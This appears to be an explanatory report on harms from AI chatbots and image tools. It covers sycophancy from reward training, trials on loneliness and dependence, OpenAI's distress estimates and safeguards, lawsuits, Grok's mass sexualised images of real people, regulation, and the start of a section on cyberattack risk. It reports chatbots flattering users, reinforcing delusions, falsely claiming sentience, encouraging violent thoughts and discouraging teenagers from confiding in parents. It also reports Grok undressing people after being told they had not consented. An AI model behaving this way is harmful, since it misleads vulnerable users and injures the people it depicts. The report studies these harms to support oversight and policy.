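After a model has learned from large amounts of text, developers adjust it with reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a request, a scoring system rates them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. OpenAI combines several ratings, called reward signals, which cover things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

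An invented example shows how this can go wrong. Someone asks whether to quit a job and put their savings into a weak business idea. One answer points out the idea's weaknesses, and another calls it brilliant.

| Answer | Quality score | User approval | Total if approval counts for 20% | Total if approval counts for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

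With these scores, training favours the flattering answer once approval counts for more than a third of the total. This can happen even if every individual rating is correct. OpenAI gave a similar explanation in its early assessment, saying that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It has not published the weights. It suspects that other changes in the update, including one to ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, also contributed.

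Experiments confirm that many people prefer flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, and that people rated the sycophantic answers as better and trusted the model more. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had 500 people talk briefly to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without telling them which was which. Asked which they would like to continue with, 55% chose the sycophantic one. They mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and they were no more likely than those who chose another chatbot to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

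This preference may not last. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots that tried to build a relationship with users to chatbots that avoided it. Friendliness differs from flattery, but developers collect ratings of both in the same way. In the first session, people rated the friendly versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. A developer who collects ratings only after first conversations will therefore overestimate how much people will like such a model a month later. In a passage quoted in Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI admitted to a version of this mistake, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

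### What happens in long conversations

Most tests of chatbots grade one answer at a time. If a user complains that a colleague has been cold to them and the chatbot replies that this must hurt, a grader would pass that answer. But if the user comes back every evening for two months with more supposed evidence of a conspiracy at work, and the chatbot sympathises each time, the user may end up with a fixed false belief even though a grader would have passed nearly every answer. Some of the harm happens outside the chat, for instance when the user stops talking to friends who disagree.

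*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The researchers used an AI model to label each message with 28 codes and checked 560 of the labels by hand. The model's labels matched theirs about as well as theirs matched each other's. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and 21% misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.

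Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations. This could mean that safeguards weaken as a conversation goes on, or that such messages keep people talking, and it isn't possible to tell which from the logs. Nor is it possible to estimate from them how often chatbots lead to delusions, because many of the participants came from a support group, others had appeared in news stories, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions.

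### The OpenAI and MIT studies

The best early evidence on ordinary users came from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, which in spring 2025 published a randomised trial and an analysis of real use. Both studies predate the April update, and OpenAI employees helped write them.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions (text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or anything the person liked), giving nine conditions. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use that disrupts the rest of life. Of the 2,539 people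 recruited, 981 finished.

After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. Every participant used ChatGPT, so there was no group without a chatbot to compare them with, and the changes could just as well be due to the season or the holidays.

People who spent more time with the chatbot ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. This is the trial's most quoted result, but participants chose how long to talk instead of being randomly assigned an amount of time. Someone going through a bad month might talk to a chatbot more and also feel lonelier.

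The randomised comparisons gave less intuitive results. For the same amount of use, both voices were associated with less loneliness and dependence than text, though the advantage faded among heavy users. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness but less dependence than open-ended ones. Adjusting for amount of use is a weakness here, because the version affected how long people talked (about 4 minutes a day with text and 6 with the expressive voice). Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can distort the comparison, so these differences deserve less confidence than randomised results usually do.

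The second study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), looked at how people use ChatGPT of their own accord. Automatic classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs such as loneliness, affection or dependence, without any person reading them. The team also surveyed over 4,000 users and followed about 6,000 of the heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode. Even among these heavy users, most almost never showed any given sign. In the top tenth, the signs appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of their conversations.

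The average participant in the trial talked to ChatGPT for 5 minutes a day and the heaviest user for 28, so the trial included few or none of the people most likely to become dependent. Test designers can't make up for this with usage records alone. OpenAI could see from its records that some people's conversations were becoming more emotional, but not whether the chatbot or something else in their lives was the cause.

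### Newer and conflicting trials

Later trials had better comparisons, though they disagree on some points. Kirk and colleagues, who work at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, used a "steering vector", a mathematical adjustment inside the model, to make it warmer or colder by precise amounts. They had 2,028 British adults talk to one of five versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They found that the warmer versions made people sadder about parting from the chatbot, by 6 points out of 100, and keener to seek AI companionship in future. But the warmth did not measurably improve or damage participants' emotional or social health.

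A moderately warm version produced the most attachment, and the typical model released in 2025 was fairly close to it. The team also looked for people who wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. This pattern occurs in addiction too, though these people were not addicts. The team estimated one extra case for every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, which suggests that an effect too small to show up in averages can still matter to a minority.

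Ibrahim and colleagues tested flattery in a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans, some of whom used no chatbot. Those who discussed personal problems with a sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those who had a neutral chatbot, though they spent just as much time with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which uncritical agreement could be harmful, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect may be smaller in everyday use.

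*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) provides the comparison most relevant to existing users. The study randomly assigned 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 services. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely by about a tenth of a standard deviation, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person. Their general well-being did not change measurably, and they worked about as much as before.

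This is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, not for company. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or talked through ideas with colleagues. If this explains the result, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier without flattering them, by answering questions they would otherwise have asked each other.

One reason for caution is that Zhao and colleagues had planned the trial to detect effects about three times as large as the one they found. Participants also knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness, and 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey compared with 74% of the one-day group. Everyone had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, which the most dependent users might refuse to do. The effect was larger among people who had used ChatGPT for longer, but it did not depend on how much time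 people spent with AI each day, which fits poorly with the idea from the OpenAI and MIT trial that heavy use causes the harm.

Other studies have found benefits. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a trial at several universities in which students with an AI programme designed for mental health became less lonely over the semester than students without it. A review, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger. It also cites one in which texting daily with a chatbot helped less than texting with a randomly chosen person, though the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

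These results conflict less than they seem to. A conversation can cheer someone up even if a year of such conversations leaves them with fewer friends, and a programme built by psychologists differs from a general assistant. There is still little evidence on effects over a whole year. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, for about 12 months. Those who stayed heavily involved reported lower well-being, mostly because they spent less time with people. But only 439 of the original 1,182 users answered the second survey, and unhappy people with few friends may be the ones who keep using such a service.

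The trials also lag behind the products. Ibrahim and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, and Kirk and colleagues used an open model from the same year. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by taking away whatever assistants people were using in early summer 2026.

### How a small share becomes a million people

In October 2025 OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users show signs of serious distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these shares of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week:

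| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Out of 800 million users |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The last column assumes 800 million weekly users, the figure OpenAI's chief executive had recently given, according to Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics. A sign that appears in one in 670 users therefore appears in more than a million people every week. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows can't be added together.

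The counts are uncertain because even a good detector makes many mistakes when it searches for something rare. In an invented example, 1,000 out of every million users are planning suicide, and the detector finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It flags 800 people correctly and 999 by mistake. Most of the people it flags are therefore not planning suicide, and the estimate is 0.18% when the true share is 0.10%. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and says it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of the real cases. The counts can also be too low, because some people who are planning suicide never mention it to a chatbot.

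Even an exact count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Any service with 800 million users will have many who are suicidal or psychotic for unrelated reasons. The count would include people ChatGPT had harmed, people it had not affected and people who had called a doctor because of it. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to know how often similar people who don't use chatbots have such crises, or to assign users to groups at random, as the trials above did for loneliness. Nobody could ethically run a trial that was expected to lead to suicides, so evidence on the worst harms will probably continue to come from individual cases and health records.

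The count is still useful for deciding how much care to take. Over a million people a week may be discussing suicide with ChatGPT, and the quality of its answers matters to each of them, whatever their reasons for using it.

### Monitoring after release

Post-deployment monitoring means collecting evidence about use and harm after release. OpenAI describes its version as a cycle in which staff define a type of harm, measure it in tests and real conversations, check the definitions with outside clinicians, change the model or product, and measure again. The cycle is especially useful for chatbots because people find new uses for them. After the April withdrawal, OpenAI said that people were relying on ChatGPT for deeply personal advice far more than a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work.

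Monitoring worked quickly in April 2025 because users could see the absurd praise in a single answer and complained about it in public. A slightly less flattering model that made people lonelier over a year would produce few complaints. Similarly, the nurses in Michigan complained about false sepsis alarms, while the patients the alarms missed went unnoticed.

A company can also measure how often something happens as a share of total use, which outsiders usually can't. But the company chooses the definitions and decides what to publish. OpenAI warns that its methods will change and that future figures may not be comparable with past ones, so a falling percentage could reflect a safer chatbot or a narrower definition.

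Incident databases give outsiders an independent record of harm from AI. The best known, the AI Incident Database, accepts reports from anyone, and its editors group reports about the same event. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has a similar monitor that searches the news automatically. Both depend heavily on journalism, so they are much more likely to record a teenager's death than ten thousand people seeing less of their friends. They also over-represent famous products and countries with a large English-language press. One widely read story can raise the number of entries by prompting other families to come forward.

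These databases also don't record how many people use each product. Fifty recorded cases would be alarming for a product with a thousand users, but for ChatGPT they would be very weak evidence of how common the harm is. The databases are better at showing that a harm can happen, and sometimes how, which helps an assessor decide what to test for. An assessor who began with the harms to avoid might have listed emotional dependence before anyone had a test for it.

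Medical records avoid some of these biases because doctors write them for other purposes. Moore and colleagues cite a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whom chatbot use may have harmed. But the notes will leave out chatbot use if the doctor never asks about it.

### Whether the safeguards work

OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025). More than 170 clinicians had helped by writing ideal answers and rating responses. ChatGPT also got easier access to crisis hotlines, reminders to take a break, and a system that passes sensitive conversations to safer models. OpenAI added emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

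OpenAI estimates that unsatisfactory responses in real conversations fell by 65% to 80%. It also reported results on deliberately difficult test conversations:

| Subject | Acceptable answers, previous GPT-5 (automatic grading) | Acceptable answers, updated GPT-5 (automatic grading) | Fewer bad answers than GPT-4o (clinicians' grading) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% | 92% | 39% |
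| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% |

The improvement is probably real, since both clinicians and automatic graders found it, but the automatic scores seem to overstate it. OpenAI used the same written guides to train the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly reflects how well the model has learned the grading criteria. By automatic grading, bad answers about psychosis fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of about 89%. The clinicians found a drop of 39%, although they compared the new model with a different older one. They also agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of the answers, so even experts are often unsure what a good answer is.

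OpenAI tested long conversations separately and estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in them. This addresses the weakness of grading single answers, at least for suicide and self-harm. But none of these figures measures whether users were better off afterwards. A trial could test this by giving some people the new safeguards later than others and following both groups for several months. It should also check whether the safeguards cause harm. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) argues that changes to an AI companion need study because the relationship can affect users' well-being, and someone who depends on a warm chatbot may suffer when it suddenly becomes more distant.

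### The lawsuits

Evidence about chatbots is now also collected and disputed in court. In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven suits against OpenAI, alleging harms that included addiction, delusions and suicide. The next month, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, and British Columbia followed in September, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026).

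On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI under their consumer protection laws. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be agreeable to win people's trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped users plan violence. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Arizona also claims ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents or friends. The suits follow a success for the states in August, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram.

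These are accusations, and the states chose their examples to win a case, so the complaints are no better than an incident database for estimating how common the harm is. But a consumer protection case also concerns what a company told its customers, so the states may not need to show that ChatGPT makes the average user lonelier, which has been hard to determine in research trials. The cases could also make public internal records that researchers have had no way to obtain.

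OpenAI replied that its protections for young people lead the industry and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, which has stricter content limits and more parental controls. It wants rules that apply to every AI company. This is reasonable, because a teenager who finds ChatGPT too strict can easily switch to a chatbot with fewer safeguards.

Levy also reports that, according to OpenAI, teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information or productivity. This is a weak answer to the states' claims, because OpenAI's own research with MIT found that emotional use is concentrated in a small group. If 98% of teenagers spent 10 minutes a day on ChatGPT and the other 2% spent four hours, the average would still be under 15 minutes.

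## Sexual images of real people made with AI

Software can put a real person's likeness into a sexual image without their consent, and the fake image can harm that person. This hazard has been the same since 2017, but making such an image used to take technical skill and now takes one typed sentence. As a result, far more people could make these images or become victims of them.

### From face swaps to one-photo apps

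In late 2017 a Reddit user who called himself "deepfakes" began posting pornographic videos with the faces of famous actresses. His program learned to reduce pictures of two people to a compact code for expression, angle and lighting, and to redraw each person's face from that code. To swap faces, it took the code from a frame of the original video and used it to draw the actress's face in that frame. This required hundreds of pictures of each person, a fast graphics card and many hours of computing. Most victims were celebrities, partly because few other people had that many pictures online. In 2019 the security firm Deeptrace counted 14,678 deepfake videos on the internet, 96% of them pornographic.

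DeepNude, an app released in June 2019, turned a single photo of a clothed woman into a fake nude in about half a minute. It had learned from nude pictures of women what to draw in place of clothes. The full version cost $50. Its developer withdrew it within days, but copies circulated, and similar software soon ran as a bot on the messaging service Telegram. By the end of July 2020, the bot's users had publicly shared altered pictures of at least 104,852 women, according to Sensity, formerly Deeptrace. In a poll of users, most said they were interested in women they knew in real life. Better image generators arrived in 2022, and in September 2023 the analysis firm Graphika counted 24 million visitors to 34 "nudify" services.

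| | Face swaps, from 2017 | One-photo apps, from 2019 | Grok on X, from December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker needs | Hundreds of pictures, a fast computer, some skill | One photo and the right app | One photo and a sentence |
| Price | Many hours of work | Free to about $50 | Free until 9 January 2026 |
| Typical victims | Celebrities | Any woman with a photo online | Anyone with a photo online, including children |
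| How the images spread | Forums and pornography sites | Chat groups | Public posts on a large social network |
| A reliable count | 14,678 videos of all kinds in 2019 | 104,852 women, from one bot | About 3 million images in 11 days |

The counts in the last row measure videos, women and images, so they can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

### Grok on X

Tools for undressing people in photos were not new by late 2025, but people no longer had to look for a disreputable website to use one. Elon Musk's company xAI had given its chatbot, Grok, an account on his social network X, where users could ask it to edit a picture and it would post the result publicly. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) describes how users flooded the account from late December with requests to undress real women and children or put them in sexual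 poses. In one case, Grok turned a schoolgirl's selfie into a picture of her in a bikini, according to Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says*.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, used AI to help sort a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images that Grok produced in 11 days. It classed 12,995 (65%) as sexualised, which scales up to about 3 million, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports. CCDH also estimated that 23,338 images showed minors. That estimate implies about 101 such images in the sample, so allowing only for sampling error, the true number could be anywhere from roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

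The figure of 3 million depends on how CCDH defined a sexualised image, and sampling error hardly affects it. CCDH counted anyone in underwear or swimwear as well as people in sexual positions, and it did not check the original photos, the prompts or whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Some of the pictures may therefore show invented people, or users who wanted to see themselves in a swimsuit, so the number of victims is unknown. It is much more certain that Grok made such images on a huge scale. The New York Times and CCDH separately estimated that it made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 tweets that mentioned Grok and found people in "minimal attire" in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women (Computer Weekly).

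X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January. Five days later it added a further restriction, saying Grok would stop undressing real people in places where this is illegal, according to IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026). The standalone Grok app reportedly continued to undress real people (Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*), so the company had made only one of the two products safer. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) described explicit images still on the Grok platform. Reuters also found that Grok produced sexualised pictures even when the user said the people shown had not consented, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026).

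### What the regulators did

Indonesia and Malaysia announced blocks on Grok in January. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation of X on 12 January. Three days later, Ofcom (2026) called X's new restrictions "a welcome development" but kept the case open. Britain's data protection regulator began its own investigation, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

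Under British law, an AI image shared on a social network falls under the same rules as any other post, according to the law firm Katten. But the law does not cover creating an illegal image in a private exchange with a chatbot, so Ofcom cannot investigate the standalone Grok service for it (Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*).

On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case again. It had found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. According to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), Ofcom has therefore set aside the part of the case about duties towards children, without ruling on it, to concentrate on illegal content. Ofcom has not yet issued even a provisional finding, and expects to publish an update before the end of the year. It can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide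 revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from X, or internet providers to block the site.

The European Commission's investigation was also undecided in early December. It concerns the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to identify, analyse and reduce the risks of their own services. Vergnolle (2026) writes in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* that X had published three annual risk reports and none mentioned Grok. In one report, X classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system under the act, so X should have assessed it. She is probably right, and X had little excuse for overlooking the hazard, because Grok had been generating images on X since 2024, when nudify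 apps were already five years old.

Her claim that Grok generated "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse is less well supported. CCDH's figure is a central estimate, not a minimum, and CCDH defines a sexualised image more broadly than most criminal laws do.

X's reports failed at the first step of any assessment, which is deciding what to include. The company that would have had to pay for safeguards also decided what the assessment covered. It had little capacity to look further, since internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. By the last quarter of that year, Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users.

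### Starting from the harm

A group of AI governance scholars has used AI-generated sexual images of real people to illustrate a different way to manage risk. They observe that developers and government institutes tend to start with something a model can do, imagine how it could lead to harm, and then put a safeguard in the model. The scholars propose starting with the harm instead. The assessor names the harm, maps every person, organisation and piece of technology that contributes to it, and only then decides where to act.

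They compare AI policy with the response to Hurricane Katrina. The government built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had failed. This made one component safer but didn't repair the weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure that had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths.

Like the hazard analysis of the sepsis alarm, this method starts with losses. But no single organisation controls the production of fake nudes in the way a hospital mostly controls its own wards, so the map has to show who can act as well as what might go wrong. The scholars suggest judging candidates by their expertise, practical capacity and independence, and by how well they represent the people affected. An AI company usually has the expertise and capacity for technical work, but lacks independence and does not represent those people.

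Their second tool is the "handoff" model, which Deirdre Mulligan and Helen Nissenbaum proposed in 2020. In this model, moving a task from a person to a machine also changes the arrangement around the task, including who can refuse, who sees the result and who is responsible. People often imagine instead that the machine replaces the person and everything else stays the same.

In 2018, someone who wanted a fake video of a colleague but lacked the skill to make it had to ask a hobbyist on a forum, who could refuse or charge too much. Somebody then had to upload the file. Once Grok did the editing, requests were refused only if xAI had built refusals into the software. Users could request, make and publish an image in a single step, and anyone who saw the request could copy it. X had previously hosted pictures that other people made, but now an account run by its sister company was making them.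 In its risk reports, X still treated child protection mostly as a matter of checking users' ages and limiting minors' access to the platform. Those measures don't protect a child whose photo an adult uploads.

### Who could act, and where

For this harm, a map of the main actors might look like this:

| Actor | What it knows | What it can do | Where its power ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset makers | Where their pictures come from | Remove abuse images and nudity before anyone trains on them | Copies that people have already downloaded |
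| Model developers | How the model responds to requests | Refuse requests, filter pictures, test for misuse | They can't see whether the person in a photo agreed |
| App stores | Which apps they list and what users complain about | Reject or remove an app | Websites don't need a store |
| Payment firms | Which businesses they serve | Stop a nudify service from collecting money | Free tools |
| Platforms and search engines | What people post, share and look for | Delete images, suspend accounts, drop search results | They often learn of an image only after it spreads |
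| Shared databases | Digital fingerprints of images that victims or experts have reported | Let many companies block the same picture | A new picture has no fingerprint yet |
| Police and courts | Evidence they can compel others to hand over | Identify and punish makers, order sites blocked | Anonymous makers and operators abroad |

In 2023 a Stanford researcher found links to more than a thousand verified images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset behind several popular image generators. Acting early in this chain can save a lot of repeated work, because cleaning a dataset once protects every model later trained on it. The governance scholars therefore think dataset makers are better placed to do the cleaning than each model developer separately. They would also involve organisations that work with victims, such as StopNCII, which helps adults block intimate images, and Take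 It Down, a similar service for people who were minors in the picture.

These services store a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the picture, so participating companies can recognise copies without exchanging the picture. This works well for a real photo that an ex-partner keeps reposting, but badly for AI-generated fakes, because a user whose fake is removed can make a slightly different one in seconds.

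Suppliers outside the AI industry can also have a lot of power. Mr. Deepfakes, the largest site for deepfake pornography, shut down in May 2025 after a service provider cut it off. In 2024, the Biden White House collected voluntary promises from payment firms to restrict services for companies that produce or publish such images, and GitHub, where programmers share code, agreed to ban tools designed for making them. Microsoft promised to try to remove from its search results copies of images that victims had reported. But a company can quietly drop a voluntary promise, and the firms most responsible for the harm have the least reason to make one.

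The governance scholars generally think policy focuses too much on models, but they accept safeguards in the model itself for sexual images of real people. Creating such an image without the person's consent is itself harmful, whereas an AI-written email does damage only if someone believes it. A filter that blocks the image therefore prevents that harm directly. Whether such safeguards can stop determined attackers is a separate dispute.

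As with the supplier's email, the model cannot distinguish an honest request from an abusive one. The same photo and words may come from a woman choosing a bikini or from a stranger, so a developer must refuse both or accept some abuse. Refusing both seems better for a tool that posts in public, since a would-be customer loses little. This difficulty does not excuse Grok's responses in the Reuters tests, because the users had told it that the people did not consent. Car makers have to design for "ordinary abuse", meaning foreseeable misuse that the manual forbids, and the scholars want the same principle applied to AI. Requests to undress people were about as foreseeable as speeding, because nudify apps had existed for six years.

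### The Take It Down Act and comparable laws

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, covers both authentic images and AI fakes. According to National Law Review, the act immediately made it a federal crime to knowingly publish certain intimate images without consent, and it gave platforms a year to set up a process for removal requests. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an image and known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation, according to JURIST's *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 ‘nudify’ websites* (2026).

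The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal rule. It announced a website for complaints (FTC, 2026) and sent warning letters to 12 nudify sites in May. In September, it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) for people whose requests had gone unanswered after 48 hours. No fine or lawsuit against a platform seems to have followed so far, and nobody appears to have measured whether victims get images removed faster or fewer people become victims.

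The law probably helps most with a single image on a site whose owner wants to stay in business. It was less suited to what happened on X, where, at CCDH's estimated rate of 190 sexualised images a minute, Grok would have produced about 550,000 more in the 48 hours allowed for one request. The victim also has to find the image before making a request.

European rules differ mainly in when they apply. Britain now has a 48-hour deadline too, whereas the EU sets no fixed one, according to *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of intimate images and deepfakes. The EU also acts earlier, on the AI systems themselves. Since 2 December 2026, an amendment to its AI Act has banned systems made to produce such content and systems sold without reasonable measures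 to prevent it (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps*, 2026). *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) includes safe prompt design and abuse detection among suitable measures.

*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most popular nudify websites were still accessible in the EU just after the ban began. A day or so is too short to judge a law, but the sites' continued availability shows how much the ban depends on other companies. The Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading, according to *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (Benton, 2026).

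Shultz and colleagues provide a baseline for judging the ban later. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and found 50 of them "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the Parliament's female members. The count includes pages that name a politician but have no surviving image, and some may never have had one. The researchers found manipulated sexual images online for eight members, all women. For 22 members, they found pages that put a link to a nudify tool next to a biography or portrait. For 26, search engines still listed pages from sites that had already gone offline, sometimes because the authorities had seized them. The researchers therefore want search engines to drop all results for a seized site automatically. They also want legal duties for app stores, payment firms and web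 hosts.

### Wrongful removal and models anyone can download

Before the Take It Down Act passed, civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would use it to remove lawful material, such as news photographs, satire or the work of consenting adult performers. The law protects a platform that deletes a lawful picture in good faith, but a platform that wrongly keeps an unlawful one risks a penalty. Suppose a moderator thinks there is a 1% chance that a request is justified. If the FTC would certainly impose the maximum penalty for a mistake, keeping the picture has an expected cost of about $530, far more than a typical post earns. Enforcement is much less certain than that, which weakens the incentive to delete but doesn't remove it. A large company can pay someone to review the picture within 48 hours, whereas a small forum run by volunteers may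 delete whatever people report.

In principle, lawmakers could address false removal requests fairly simply, by letting the person who posted a picture appeal and by penalising people who knowingly make false requests. The picture could stay offline during the appeal, since a delay usually harms a satirist less than continued exposure harms a victim.

Bans on the tools raise a similar problem. Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and in July 2026 xAI sued to block it as unconstitutional. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees with xAI and calls the law "ridiculously overbroad", although he thinks people who use these apps deserve to be shunned. A ban can be too broad and still miss much of the harm, because some of the tools are ordinary image generators that people have adapted.

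Models that anyone can download are the hardest to control. Someone who runs a generator on a home computer can remove any filter, and no company can suspend their account or keep a record of what they make. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for the second version of its Stable Diffusion generator in 2022, but many users kept the first version, and people can also retrain a filtered model with a small collection of nude pictures. Shultz and colleagues want the EU ban to cover the misuse of such models. A government could enforce that against a website that offers one to the public, but hardly against a person who runs one at home.

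Free models that can make such images only partly weaken the case for safeguards in commercial products. These models had been available for three years when Grok began posting such images, yet most of the people who used Grok had presumably never installed one. xAI could also change Grok for every user within days, which nobody can do with copies of free models on private computers. The remaining places to act against images made with those copies are the sites where people publish them, the search engines that lead to them, and the courts.

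## AI-assisted cyberattacks and attempts to put numbers on the risk

A cyberattack usually does harm only after a series of steps, whereas a fake sexual image harms the person in it as soon as somebody makes it. Most of these steps depend on things an AI developer can't observe, such as who is attacking and how well the target has protected itself. Two research teams nevertheless proposed ways to calculate how much AI adds to the risk, one in December 2025 and the other in January 2026. AI-assisted attacks rose sharply in the year that followed, so some of the teams' assumptions can now be compared with events.

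### Why a test score is not a risk estimate

Developers measure an AI model's hacking ability with benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks that a computer can mark. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the Cybench tasks in May 2024 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 55% in 2025.

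This doesn't mean that hackers can now steal four times as much. A puzzle stays the same while someone works on it, and nobody loses money when it is solved. Real losses depend on how many people want to attack, what they are after and what defences they face. A spy who hopes to go unnoticed for years will use the same skill differently from a gang that wants a quick ransom. A hospital with working backups may recover in a day from an attack that would disrupt a hospital without them for a month.

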